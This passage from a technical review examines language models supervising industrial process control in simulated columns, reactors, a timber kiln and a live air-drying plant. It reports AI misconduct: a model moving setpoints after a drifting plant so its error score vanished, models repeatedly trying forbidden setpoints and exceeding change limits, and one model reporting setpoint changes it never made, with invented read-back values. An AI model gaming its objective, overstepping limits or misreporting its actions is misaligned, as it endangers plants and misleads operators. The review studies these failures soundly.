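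This variant ran only at the normal operating point, without a gate and with the original prompt. The test doesn't show how a language model over PID would perform in target acquisition, where moving the setpoint might help.

### How the language model came to follow the plant

The language model's worst disturbance-rejection runs came from a misunderstanding of its task. The clearest case was an operating point with 120% of the normal feed flow and 55% light component in the feed:

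1. The column started on specification. After five minutes, the feed flow rose by a further 20%.
2. The light component in the bottom product rose above 1%, and the MPC began to correct it.
3. The prompt told the language model to minimise the IAE but didn't define it as the deviation from the operator's specification. Suppose the bottom product was at 1.5%. A setpoint of 1.5% would make the gap between setpoint and measurement disappear at once, although the product would still be wrong. The language model read the instruction this way and proposed a setpoint close to the latest measurement.
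4. The MPC accepted the new setpoint and stopped pulling the column back towards 1%.
5. The column drifted further, and at the next decision the language model moved the setpoint after it.

In the worst documented case, the bottom product reached 69% light component. The language model followed the plant like this in six of the ten runs and behaved reasonably in the other four. The median integral absolute error (IAE) was 6.40 and the highest was 11.46, while the four reasonable runs stayed below about 0.3.

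Rosenthal had chosen a second operating point, with the same high feed flow but 45% light component, as a comparison that was expected to behave well, but it had the same fault in the top product. In five of ten runs, the language model lowered the setpoint as the purity fell, until the column collapsed. The model described this mechanism in its written reasons, so an engineer reading the log could have found the error.

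To test whether ambiguity was the cause, Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction to the prompt and changed nothing else. The results for the 20% rise in feed flow, with ten runs per prompt at each point, were:

| Feed flow and light component in feed | Runs that followed the plant, old prompt | New prompt | Median IAE, old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120%, 55% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.40 | 0.126 |
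| 120%, 45% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.41 | 0.100 |
| 80%, 55% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.079 | 0.037 |

The drop in failures from six in ten runs to none is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011), and it supports Rosenthal's view that the language model had misread the task rather than being incapable of it. However, zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The ten new runs at each point were also numerically identical, so they are strong evidence about one situation but provide little about others.

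At the first operating point, the language model with the new prompt held the specification at all twelve decisions. That is the right behaviour, but an MPC with a fixed setpoint does the same without a language model. Rosenthal tested the new prompt only on disturbance rejection, so we don't know whether an instruction that makes the language model hold its setpoint would also remove its advantage in target acquisition. The main results all come from the old prompt, because Rosenthal had committed in advance not to change the prompt after seeing the results.

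### Why the gate contained the drift but did not reverse it

Rosenthal tested the gate with the old prompt at the normal operating point and the three in the table above. At the point where six of ten runs had followed the plant, the gate cut the 95th-percentile IAE from 11.46 to 0.774 and the median from 6.40 to 0.486. The combined error in the bad runs, averaged over the hour, fell from about 19 percentage points to 1.3. At the point with the sagging top product, the 95th percentile fell from 9.48 to 0.604. An earlier, smaller test gave the same result.

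The gate did this by blocking only 23 of the 120 proposals at the first point and 24 of 120 at the second. It let the early ones through because each was harmless over the next 30 minutes. The relevant limit allowed up to 3% light component in the bottom product. If the language model raised its setpoint from 1% to 1.5%, then to 2% and 2.4%, all three changes would pass. If it then proposed 3.2%, the gate would block that and keep the last accepted setpoint, 2.4%. The column would stay within its limit, but the bottom product would contain more than twice the specified amount of light component, because the gate had no rule setting 1% as the goal.

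None of the runs that Rosenthal checked, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification during the hour. In the smaller test, 7 of the gate's 48 blocks stopped the language model's attempts to return to the specification, because the simulator predicted a negative flow on the way. This didn't happen in the larger test.

The added instruction, without the gate, gave a median IAE of 0.126 at this operating point, about a quarter of the gate's 0.486. For this fault, clarifying the task worked better than containing the consequences. But Rosenthal could write the instruction only after finding the fault, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone having to know about it. Nobody tested the instruction and the gate together.

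### The 590 blocked proposals

Across its whole test, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. In 534 of these blocks, the simulator predicted that the top product would exceed 99% light component. That figure was both the specification and the upper limit, so any overshoot would break the limit. These blocks, which were most of the total, were unrelated to a language model that followed the plant.

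When the feed changed, the MPC's normal correction left the top product between 0.0036 and 0.063 percentage points too pure. The simulation gate counted this as a violation regardless of what the language model proposed. It is odd to call this unsafe, because excess purity is inefficient rather than hazardous. Skogestad notes that making a product purer than necessary uses extra energy and reduces capacity.

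Rosenthal sorted the 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 |
| The gate replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| The run ended, because there was no earlier setpoint to fall back on | 51 |

For three of the four disturbances at the normal operating point, the gate accepted the first of twelve proposals and blocked the rest in every run. The setpoint stayed at the specification, and the language model had no further influence on the column. As a result, control improved or stayed the same. With 20% less feed, the median IAE fell from 0.198 to 0.061.

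Rosenthal concludes from such results that the gate corrected actively harmful proposals. The proposals were harmful, but the gate would have blocked good ones at the same moments. With the richer feed it did block good ones, as all 110 blocked proposals were the specification itself. Code that ignored the language model after its first answer would have done just as well in these runs.

These runs also show that the two MPCs differ. With the setpoint at the specification throughout, the gated configuration should perform like the MPC alone if both use the same MPC settings. But when the feed flow dropped, its IAE was 0.061, against 0.021 for the MPC alone, and with the richer feed it was 0.004 against 0.012. The language model's lower error than the MPC alone on the richer feed, in the earlier table, is therefore not evidence of skill, because the model proposed the specification every time.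 When the feed flow dropped, the language model's choices roughly tripled the error, from 0.061 to 0.198. The rest of the nearly tenfold gap to the MPC alone must have another cause, perhaps different weights.

The gate's most awkward result is the 51 runs that ended when it blocked a proposal. Fifty of them were at 80% of the normal feed flow, where the language model had behaved well without the gate. In these runs, the language model first proposed the specification itself as its setpoints. The gate blocked this because the simulator predicted that the top product would be 0.048 percentage points too pure after six seconds, and the gate had no earlier setpoint to use instead. All 50 runs ended before the disturbance arrived, as Rosenthal had predicted. The other run, at the high-feed point with no disturbance, ended when the language model opened with setpoints of 98% and 2%.

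The most useful repair would be to move the specification slightly inside the limit, by at least the overshoot that the MPC normally leaves. Rosenthal ranks this ahead of tolerating a brief overshoot at the start and choosing a better fallback than the last accepted setpoint. None of these repairs has been tried on the column.

The gate scored a 100% detection rate. Rosenthal warns against reading this as a success, because the simulation that made each decision also supplied the correct answer used to score it. The rate shows that the software logged its decisions consistently. It doesn't count the early steps of the drift as misses, although those were the gate's real failures.

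### A second language model

Rosenthal repeated the 1,600 ungated runs with Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Only 686 finished. Rosenthal attributes all 914 failures to the simulated plant rather than to the service that hosted the model.

| Task | Completed runs | Nemotron's IAE relative to MPC | DeepSeek's IAE relative to MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance rejection | 653 of 800 | 1.69 | 10.18 |
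| Target acquisition | 33 of 800 | About 0.34 | 0.35 |

In disturbance rejection, the second model also did worse than the MPC, though by much less. This result is fairly solid because completed runs covered all 16 operating points. The close agreement in target acquisition means very little because it comes from the 4% of runs that were completed, at only eight operating points, probably the easiest ones. Rosenthal says it doesn't confirm the DeepSeek result. The same caution should apply to DeepSeek, which lost about half its runs on this task.

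The comparison also can't show why the two models differ, because Nemotron ran with less randomness and without the step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek used. Both settings affected control in preliminary runs without any disturbance. Control was nearly perfect at low randomness, deteriorated abruptly at a higher setting and recovered when the model reasoned before answering.

Two other models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2, failed every trial run (20 and 10, respectively) because they couldn't keep to the required output format. An older Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters kept to the format when it ran at full precision, but it didn't stay coherent over several decisions. Its IAE was 1.234 in a run where the larger models had an IAE of zero. It had passed simpler tests with a single decision, so an engineer who tried only one prompt would have missed the problem.

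### One column, one author and no change of setpoint

The fifth scenario was supposed to raise the top specification by half a percentage point, to 99.5%. The software kept the old specification, by mistake or by an inherited convention, so the scenario became an hour with no disturbance, as Rosenthal discloses. The experiment therefore never tested an ordinary setpoint change, which is one of the main reasons to have a supervisor. The gate would have blocked the change anyway, because its limit is 99%.

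All the results come from one simulated two-component column at constant pressure, and the gate's simulator matched the plant exactly. Rosenthal says the design could be useful in semiconductor manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and water treatment, but describes this as a property of the architecture, not a result of the experiment.

Rosenthal designed, ran and interpreted the study alone, and it is a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed. However, Rosenthal set the thresholds for success before any language-model run, made the data and decisions public, and reported the predictions that failed. One failed prediction was that the gate would block almost nothing at the normal operating point, but it blocked 330 proposals there. This openness also lets readers find the high failure rate behind the main result and the discrepancy between the two MPCs.

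Rosenthal recommends leaving steady operation to the MPC, using the language model only when the column is far from its target, and checking every proposal with the gate. Both halves of the result support this recommendation, but Rosenthal leaves building and testing such a system to a later study. The system would need conventional software to decide when the language model takes over, and a gate that doesn't block startup at low feed.

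## Can a language model diagnose a fault and choose a safe recovery?

In Rosenthal's distillation test, the feed changed but the equipment always worked. A fault is a failure or deterioration of the equipment, such as a worn pump, a blocked pipe or a drifting sensor. Fault-tolerant control means keeping a plant running safely despite a fault. It involves noticing the fault, working out which component is responsible (diagnosis) and moving the plant to a state in which it can run safely (recovery).

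### Why faults suit a language model

Engineers program responses to the faults they expect, such as the low-level interlock on the heated tank. But if the outlet blocks while the spare pump is away for repair, there is probably no programmed response, and an operator has to work out a recovery or shut the plant down. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) regard conventional methods as indispensable for faults that engineers anticipated, but see a possible role for language models when no recovery has been planned.

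Much of the knowledge for such a decision is in drawings, interlock lists, operating procedures and maintenance records. Unlike an MPC, an operator can use these, but often under pressure, because one fault can set off dozens of alarms in quick succession. Serious faults are also rare, so the operator on shift may never have dealt with one. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, operators under stress often work from memory and depart from the written procedure. A language model can go through the whole procedure in seconds each time a fault occurs.

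This argument is strongest for faults that nobody anticipated. These are also the hardest to test, because a researcher has to anticipate a fault to program it into a simulator.

### Recovery as a route between states

A finite state machine describes a plant as a list of operating modes, called states, and the permitted changes between them, called transitions. Here is one for the heated tank after its level has fallen too low:

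| State | What the equipment does | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Normal | Feed and outlet open, heater on | 1 |
| 1. Low-level trip | Feed and outlet closed, heater off | 2 |
| 2. Refill | Feed open, outlet closed, heater off | 1, 3 |
| 3. Warm-up | Feed and outlet closed, heater on | 0, 1 |

The recovery path is 1 → 2 → 3 → 0. Going directly from 1 to 3 would heat the element while it is uncovered, so that transition isn't on the allowed list. Transitions can also have conditions, called guards. For example, the change from refill to warm-up could require the liquid to cover the element.

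In the same 2025 study as the two-heater experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether language models could find such paths. They gave a model a faulty state, a normal state and the state machine as a line of code, which for the tank would be {0: [1], 1: [2], 2: [1, 3], 3: [0, 1]}. The model proposed a path, and other agents checked it step by step and reported any transition that didn't exist. The model then had up to five more attempts.

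The state machines were random, with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. The results tables cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200, although the abstract gives 180. These are the averages over the ten sizes:

| Model | Valid path at first attempt | Valid path within five reprompts | Steps beyond the shortest path | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 0.3 | 3.2 s |
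| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% | 0.8 | 2.2 s |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% | 1.7 | 19 s |

The LLaMA model did reasonably well on small machines but solved only 30% of those with 20 or 25 states. Reprompting did not help much, because the model usually proposed a path it had already tried, despite an instruction not to repeat paths.

GPT-4o-mini's reported 100% success rate on the smallest machines is doubtful. Its first attempt succeeded on only 75% of them, so reaching 100% would have required reprompts, yet the average number of reprompts was zero. Its average detour of 1.07 steps matches 16 extra steps over 15 machines, whereas an average over all 20 would be a multiple of 0.05. The model may have failed on the other five, or they may have had no valid path, since the random generator didn't guarantee one.

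An ordinary graph search would have solved all these problems. Breadth-first search lists the states one step from the start, then those two steps away, and continues until it reaches the goal. On the tank it finds state 2, then state 3, then state 0. Even with 300 transitions, this takes a computer less than a millisecond. The search finds a shortest path if one exists, and otherwise shows that there is none. If some transitions are riskier than others, engineers can weight each one by its risk and use a similar algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight.

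The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o can follow a list of rules and correct its mistakes, but not that a plant needs it for this job. The states were only numbers, so the models' ability to read manuals and logs didn't help. *From Detection to Action*, by Vyas, Mercangöz and others, agrees that a language model shouldn't replace graph search. It proposes using the model to interpret symptoms described in words, make trade-offs between setpoints and explain its proposals to operators. The researchers also hope engineers will be able to add a new fault or sensor by updating the plant's documentation instead of redesigning the controller.

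### From a known fault to a tested action

The system in *From Detection to Action* gives the language model this documentation as a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For the heated tank, it might link the warm-up state to the heater and the heater to its minimum liquid level. A recovery then proceeds as follows:

1. Conventional monitoring software detects a deviation and passes on the symptom and the fault.
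2. Prepared queries fetch the relevant part of the knowledge graph and add it to the prompt.
3. A planning agent chooses a route through the plant's states, and an action agent turns it into commands or setpoints. Both are language models.
4. A simulator applies the actions to a copy of the plant that has the same fault.
5. Deterministic checks compare the outcome with interlocks, operating limits, the permitted recovery time and limits on actuator movement.
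6. If a check fails, the reason goes into a new prompt. If no plan passes in time, a safety fallback takes over.

The time limit has to suit the plant. Suppose the tank's heater sticks at 70% power, which would eventually warm the tank from 80 to 100 °C. With a time constant of 120 s, the temperature reaches the 95 °C trip point after 120 · ln 4, or about 166 s. A system that needs 50 s per plan can make at most three attempts, and fewer if the recovery action takes a while to work.

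The researchers tested the system on two simulated plants, a mixing unit and a stirred reactor. They used two small, fast language models that are now old. The mixing unit, based on laboratory equipment at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, has four connected tanks, on/off valves, a main pump and a bypass pump. The stirred reactor has three PID loops, for feed flow, liquid level and temperature. The action agent could change the loops' setpoints but not their gains. The researchers ran each model ten times per fault.

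| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Pump degradation | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Poor heat transfer from fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Pump degradation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
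| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For the mixing unit, the researchers report 60 successes out of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 out of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, but the itemised results add up to 50 and 41 out of 50. The ten extra successes per model may be the ten trials in which there was no fault. In that case, GPT-4o-mini recovered from 82% of the faults, not 85%.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a required actuator, but it sometimes added an unnecessary one. When a pump was degraded, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it also switched on the main pump. The planning agent had already chosen a route that accounted for the fault, but the action agent then decided separately about the pump. In the sensor-fault runs, the action agent made no mistakes, but the planning agent often chose the bypass when the normal route was still usable.

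To prevent the extra activations, the researchers suggest restricting the action agent to the actuators that belong to the chosen state. But the knowledge graph already lists those actuators, so software that enforces the list could also send the commands itself, without the agent. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where a rule base already covers the problem and recovery is a lookup. Much of the mixing-unit task seems to fit that description.

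The reactor is a better test because the model can't look up which setpoint to change in a table. When fouling reduced heat transfer, the temperature loop opened the cooling valve as far as it would go, and the temperature still rose. Another PID correction or a lower temperature setpoint would not have helped. The language model reduced the feed instead, so the reaction produced less heat. If full feed releases 100 kW and the fouled jacket can remove only 80 kW, the plant must cut production by about a fifth to keep the temperature steady.

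A run counted as a success only if one of the model's proposals passed the checks within five reprompts, so a rescue by the fallback counted as a failure. This measures the language model fairly, but an engineer would also want to know how well the fallback did. If its fixed rules kept the reactor going in most of the runs where the model failed, there would be less reason to use a language model. The study does not compare the model with any other method, such as a numerical search over the three setpoints with the same simulator.

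A call to the action agent took two to three seconds, but a complete reactor run took an average of 52 s with GPT-4.1-mini and 43 s with GPT-4o-mini. Runs on the mixing unit took 33 s and 41 s respectively and included several decisions. These times are short enough for many batch processes and slow supervisory decisions, but the researchers rule out anything that needs a response in milliseconds.

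Feedback corrected some mistakes but not others. When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two reprompts per run and always found safe setpoints. GPT-4o-mini failed whenever its first proposal was wrong. In their discussion, the researchers report 100% success for GPT-4.1-mini in all scenarios, but it failed twice with fouling.

### The diagnosis was part of the input

The monitoring software identified the fault before the language model started, so this experiment tested recovery but not diagnosis. The gate also relied on that diagnosis. Suppose the reactor is overheating because of fouling, but the monitoring software reports a stuck cooling valve. The simulator then tests the proposed setpoints on a reactor with a stuck valve and clean heat-transfer surfaces. It may approve a feed rate that the real, fouled reactor can't handle.

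The simulator can only test recoveries from faults that somebody has modelled. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. It weakens the main argument for using a language model, which is meant to help with unforeseen faults. For a new fault, the safe response is the fallback, which may be the same shutdown that the plant would have had without the model.

For actions that take a long time, such as a slow change of setpoint, Vyas and colleagues recommend that software keep comparing the plant's response with the simulator's prediction after the action has begun. On the heated tank, suppose the simulator predicts that a cut in heater power will lower the temperature by 2 °C in three minutes. If the temperature has fallen by only 0.5 °C by then, the diagnosis or the simulator is probably wrong, and the software can stop the action and hand over to the fallback. This works only if the plant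 can tolerate the first few minutes of a wrong action.

### Conditions for deployment

The tutorial gives no performance figures. It proposes conditions that a plant must meet before using such a system, most importantly that the language model never has authority to execute anything. The validator has to suit the kind of recovery. A check against the plant drawings, like Schall's, can't detect that a temperature setpoint is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum, so setpoint changes have to be tested in a simulation. When a fault requires a change of operating mode followed by new setpoints, the software also has to track which stage it has reached. Otherwise the language model may treat a bad setpoint as a sign that the operating mode was wrong.

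Vyas and colleagues call a complete log non-negotiable for industrial use. For each proposal, it should record the information the model received, the validator's verdict and the outcome. The plant should also fix the version of the language model and replay recorded faults before every update to check that the validator still accepts the proposals, even if their wording changes. These precautions help only if the provider doesn't change the model without notice, which Vyas and colleagues warn can happen with cloud services.

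They think building the knowledge graph takes more work than any other part of deployment. Someone has to collect the plant's drawings, interlock lists, operating limits and fault catalogues, and people have to review the safety-critical parts even if software extracts them. They also say the graph should be complete for "the fault scenarios of interest" before a plant moves to more realistic trials. That requirement is sensible, but a conventional recovery system also needs a list of fault scenarios. The hoped-for advantage with unforeseen faults has therefore not yet been shown. An experiment could test for it by leaving some faults out of the graph.

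### The timber kiln that no model saved

A test at RISE, a Swedish state-owned research institute, came closer to real diagnosis because nobody told the models what was wrong. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that AI agents had to monitor drying in a simulated timber kiln at a sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, and the timber was ruined in the simulation without any alarm.

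The article doesn't name the models, list their tools or give the number of runs, so the result could come from a few weak models with one attempt each. The result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would with the best current models. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, puts much of the emphasis on the tools, which determine what an agent can observe and what damage it can do.

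The test belongs to a project called OTTO, which aims to connect industrial control systems securely to modern IT. The project is scheduled to run from April 2026 to April 2029, has 11.8 million kronor in funding, and includes plans for pilots in real environments, according to the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's project page, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

A slowly drifting sensor is hard to catch because the controller hides the drift. A kiln dries timber with warm, humid air. If the air is too dry, the surface of the wood dries and shrinks faster than the core, and the wood cracks. Suppose the controller holds the relative humidity at 60%, and the reading drifts upwards by half a percentage point per hour. As with the drifting level measurement in the water-tank study, integral action keeps the false reading at the setpoint. If the sensor reads b too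 high, then

true humidity = 60% − b

After 30 hours, b is 15 percentage points. The display still shows 60%, while the air in the kiln is at 45% and the timber is cracking.

Any gate that relies on this sensor will miss the drift, as with the faulty temperature sensor on the tank, and a low-humidity alarm set at 50% won't sound. A language model that receives only the reading and the setpoint can't detect the drift either, however capable it is, because the two values match.

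The drift does show in the actuators. To dry the air to 45%, the kiln has to open its vents wider or spray in less moisture than it normally does at 60%. A language model might detect this if its tools provided the vent position and records of similar batches. It would need many hours of data, because a drift of half a percentage point per hour is hard to distinguish from normal variation in a few readings.

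RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable. Elektroniktidningen gives the example of 50 degrees, which can be normal in a timber kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions would help a language model avoid basic misunderstandings and find related sensors. They wouldn't reveal the drift in the example above, because 60% is a reasonable value for a kiln.

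### How to catch a false reading

The most direct remedy is a second sensor. If each sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the readings differ by about 4.2 percentage points, which takes eight and a half hours if the gap grows by half a point per hour. Averaging ten independent readings from each sensor lowers the threshold to about 1.3 percentage points and the time to less than three hours.

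If two sensors disagree, their readings show that one is wrong, but not which. With three, the controller can use the median. If they read 60%, 45% and 46%, the median is 46%, and the controller can start humidifying the air at once. The median becomes unreliable if the sensors drift together, which is quite possible with three identical sensors in the same hot, damp air. It's safer to use sensors that work on different principles, or to have someone check the readings regularly with a calibrated handheld meter.

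Where a second sensor is impractical, the laws of physics can provide a check. Energy and mass have to add up, and the amount by which the measurements fail to do so is called a residual. For the heated tank, 50% power at full flow warms the feed from 30 to 80 °C, so with the heater power u in percent, the flow F as a fraction of full flow and the measured temperatures in °C, the residual is

r = u − F · (T_tank − T_feed)

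In normal operation, r = 50 − 1 · (80 − 30) = 0. If the tank's sensor starts to read 5 °C too low, the PID loop holds the reading at 80 °C while the tank is really at 85 °C. Keeping the tank at 85 °C takes 55% power, so r rises to 5. Neither temperature reading looks unusual, but the two are inconsistent with the heater power.

A kiln allows a similar check with water. The timber gets lighter as it dries, and the lost water leaves with the vented air. At 60 °C, each kilogram of dry air carries about 83 g of water at 60% relative humidity, but only 60 g at 45%. Suppose the vents release 1,800 kg of dry air per hour and the fresh air brings in 6 g of water per kilogram. If the faulty sensor's reading of 60% were correct, the kiln would be removing about 139 kg of water per hour, but a scale under the timber shows a loss of only about 98 kg, which matches 45%. The check requires a scale and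 an airflow measurement, and it has to include any sprayed water.

In *From Detection to Action*, the monitoring software for the stirred reactor compared balance residuals and other signals with their normal range in fault-free operation. The reactor tests didn't include a faulty sensor, so they don't show how well this method catches sensor drift. The normal range should be fixed beforehand, because software that keeps updating it from recent data will come to treat a slow enough drift as normal.

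A residual shows that something is wrong, but often not what. On the tank, r also rises to 5 if the feed sensor reads 5 °C too high or the heater has lost about 9% of its output. A language model could help find the cause because a maintenance log may contain it, for example by recording that a new feed sensor was installed on Monday and the residual began on Tuesday. The fault-tolerant control study did not test a language model on this task, and neither did the kiln test, as far as its published account shows.

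Until someone has found the cause, the deterministic layer shouldn't rely on any gate that depends on the suspect sensor. It can reduce the model's authority, for example to advisory mode, as Misra and colleagues propose for poor sensor data. On the kiln, it could also have stopped the drying and called an operator, which would at least have produced the missing alarm.

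## What has been tested on real production equipment?

The kiln, the distillation column and the stirred reactor were all simulated. Trials on full-size equipment are much rarer. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports what is probably the most detailed one so far, in which language models changed setpoints on a running air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research.

### An air-drying plant with commercial equipment

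The plant supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that industrial dry rooms need. Its dryer, air-handling unit and chiller are commercial products, and a PLC runs them. Several research groups use the plant every day, but it makes nothing for sale.

Air returning from the chamber mixes with pre-cooled fresh air and passes through the desiccant rotor, a turning wheel of drying material. It comes out with a frost point near −40 °C, so frost would form only on surfaces colder than that. About two thirds of this air goes to the air-handling unit, which can cool, heat or humidify it before it returns to the chamber. The plant heats the rest to about 130 °C and sends it back through the rotor to drive out the absorbed water.

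Operators normally choose the setpoints in supervisory software or on a web page. The language models worked at the same level, with a deterministic layer between them and the PLC below.

### What the models knew about the plant

Joo and Kim store their knowledge of the plant in an "ontology tower", a graph of facts about this one system. It has 162 nodes. Of these, 42 are measured points and setpoints, 33 are links between points and PLC addresses, 34 are assumptions, 24 are operating notes, 16 are quantities calculated from measurements, and 13 are pieces of equipment.

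Software works out how far each value is from direct measurement:

level = 1 + the highest level among the nodes it depends on

A node that depends on nothing, such as the chilled-water setpoint, has level 0. The water temperature is at level 1, the supply-air temperature at 2 and the chamber temperature at 3. The links also show which values to recalculate when an assumption turns out to be wrong. For example, four calculated quantities depend on an assumed air pressure of 1013 hPa, so an engineer who measures a different pressure can identify them immediately.

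In the main test, the models received a text version of the graph, about 45,000 characters long. It covered each sensor and its known faults, the connections between machines, the operating limits and the lessons of past incidents. One of those lessons is that the drying unit can go through an abnormal cycle while its status flag shows normal operation. The text left out the 16 calculated quantities, so the study doesn't show whether the physics in the graph helps.

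### Nine tasks from the plant's records

Joo and Kim first tested the models on recorded data, without giving them access to the controls. In five of the nine tasks, the model had to interpret readings from the plant's display. In the other four, it had to diagnose a real incident, such as a drying unit that kept stopping itself. Each task included data that could lead the model to a plausible but wrong conclusion. For example, it could blame a fault for two unscheduled stops, when the unit's automatic control had caused them.

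Given only PLC addresses and raw numbers, the models avoided the main trap in about 6% of trials. Adding names and units raised this to 60.5%, and adding the plant text raised it to 80.2%. The table gives the average score, out of 1, for the whole task. The first column of scores is calculated from the published gains.

| Model | Names and units only | Plant text in the prompt | Plant documents behind a search tool | Graph behind query tools |
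|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.2, about 750 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The smallest model with the text scored higher than the largest model without it. This result is useful for a plant that wants to keep its data on site and can run only a small model.

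However, the text helped mainly because it contained the answers. In the three tasks whose answers it stated, trap avoidance rose by 45 to 70 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. In the two diagnosis tasks whose lessons it didn't contain, avoidance rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. In the remaining four tasks, the models already avoided the trap every time without the text.

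In this study, language models that could search the plant's journal did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, although the case for using them in diagnosis assumes that they will consult manuals and maintenance logs. Joo and Kim removed two lessons from the prompt and left the original records in the searchable journal. In the task about an oscillating drying unit, the average score then fell from 0.885 to 0.642, mostly because the models lacked the information that switching the unit to manual mode would stop the oscillation. Putting the record in the prompt restored the score. An engineer who wants a model to use the record of a past incident should therefore put it in the prompt or have software fetch it every time.

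The language model GPT-5.6 Sol graded all these answers. Its verdicts on the traps agreed well with those of a second model, but the human check covered only seven trials, and agreement there was just below the threshold Joo and Kim had set in advance.

### Setpoint changes on the running plant

The models also controlled the plant itself. In 14 live runs, they sent 61 commands to the deterministic layer, which accepted 36 and blocked 25. Every command took the same path:

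1. **Permitted variable:** the layer checks that the setpoint is on the list for this run. Each list had one entry.
2. **Permitted range:** the humidity setpoint has to lie between 3% and 7%, or the supply-air temperature setpoint between 15 and 21 °C.
3. **Recent human change:** the layer checks whether a person has written to the plant recently. Without this check, a model could undo an operator's correction without knowing the reason for it.
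4. **Change limits:** the layer applies the plant's existing rules for automated changes. These set absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes.
5. **Write:** the layer sends the new value to the plant.
6. **Read back:** it reads the setpoint again, which reveals a write that had no effect.
7. **Record:** it logs the command, whether accepted or refused.

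Joo and Kim told the model the goal, but not which setpoint it could change or by how much. It had to learn these limits from which changes were refused. Every ten minutes, a script prompted the model to continue, and at the end the script restored the original setpoint. Most runs used GLM-5.2, and some of the dew-point runs used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dew-point task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. All eight runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and the dew point stayed in that range until the run ended. Small changes to the humidity setpoint were enough. In one run, the model raised it from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point came close to the top of the range.

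In the temperature task, the chamber had to warm by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. Four of six runs succeeded, after 57 to 65 minutes. In one failed run, the model issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Both failed runs started with the chamber unusually warm from daytime experiments, so the target may have been unreachable.

Twelve successes in 14 runs is a good result, but the tasks were easy. Each needed only a small change to one setpoint, and the target bands were wide. Joo and Kim did not test a conventional controller for comparison. A fixed rule that raised the humidity setpoint by one percentage point might have controlled the dew point just as well.

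They also ran no test in which the setpoint stayed where it was, and the temperature results need one. According to Joo and Kim, raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree warms the chamber by at most 0.2 °C, and the time constant is roughly three hours. The cumulative limit allowed 3 °C of changes. Made all at once, these would eventually warm the chamber by

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 °C

but after one hour by only

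0.6 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.17 °C

In the successful runs, the chamber warmed by at least 0.3 °C in about that time. Either it responds faster at first than a single time constant suggests, or something besides the model was warming it.

### Blocked commands and invented ones

The 25 blocked commands failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint not permitted in this run | 11 |
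| Desiccant-rotor setpoint not permitted | 3 |
| Fan setpoint not permitted | 1 |
| Cumulative limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

The 15 attempts to change forbidden setpoints occurred partly because the test made the model discover the permitted one by trial. The plant's own documentation also recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so following it led to a refusal. The nine attempts to exceed the cumulative limit are more worrying. One temperature run ended because the layer had blocked five commands in a row.

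No command failed the checks on range, hourly change or waiting time. Nobody changed anything by hand during the runs, so the check for recent human changes had nothing to detect. The live runs therefore tested only part of the write path.

The models' reports to the researchers were much less reliable than their control of the plant. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data available when it made them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 4% to 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the main judge of these claims, including its own, but a second judge gave similar figures.

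In at least four of the 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. In the worst case, a temperature run, it sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. It twice detected that the setpoint hadn't changed and attributed this to the plant.

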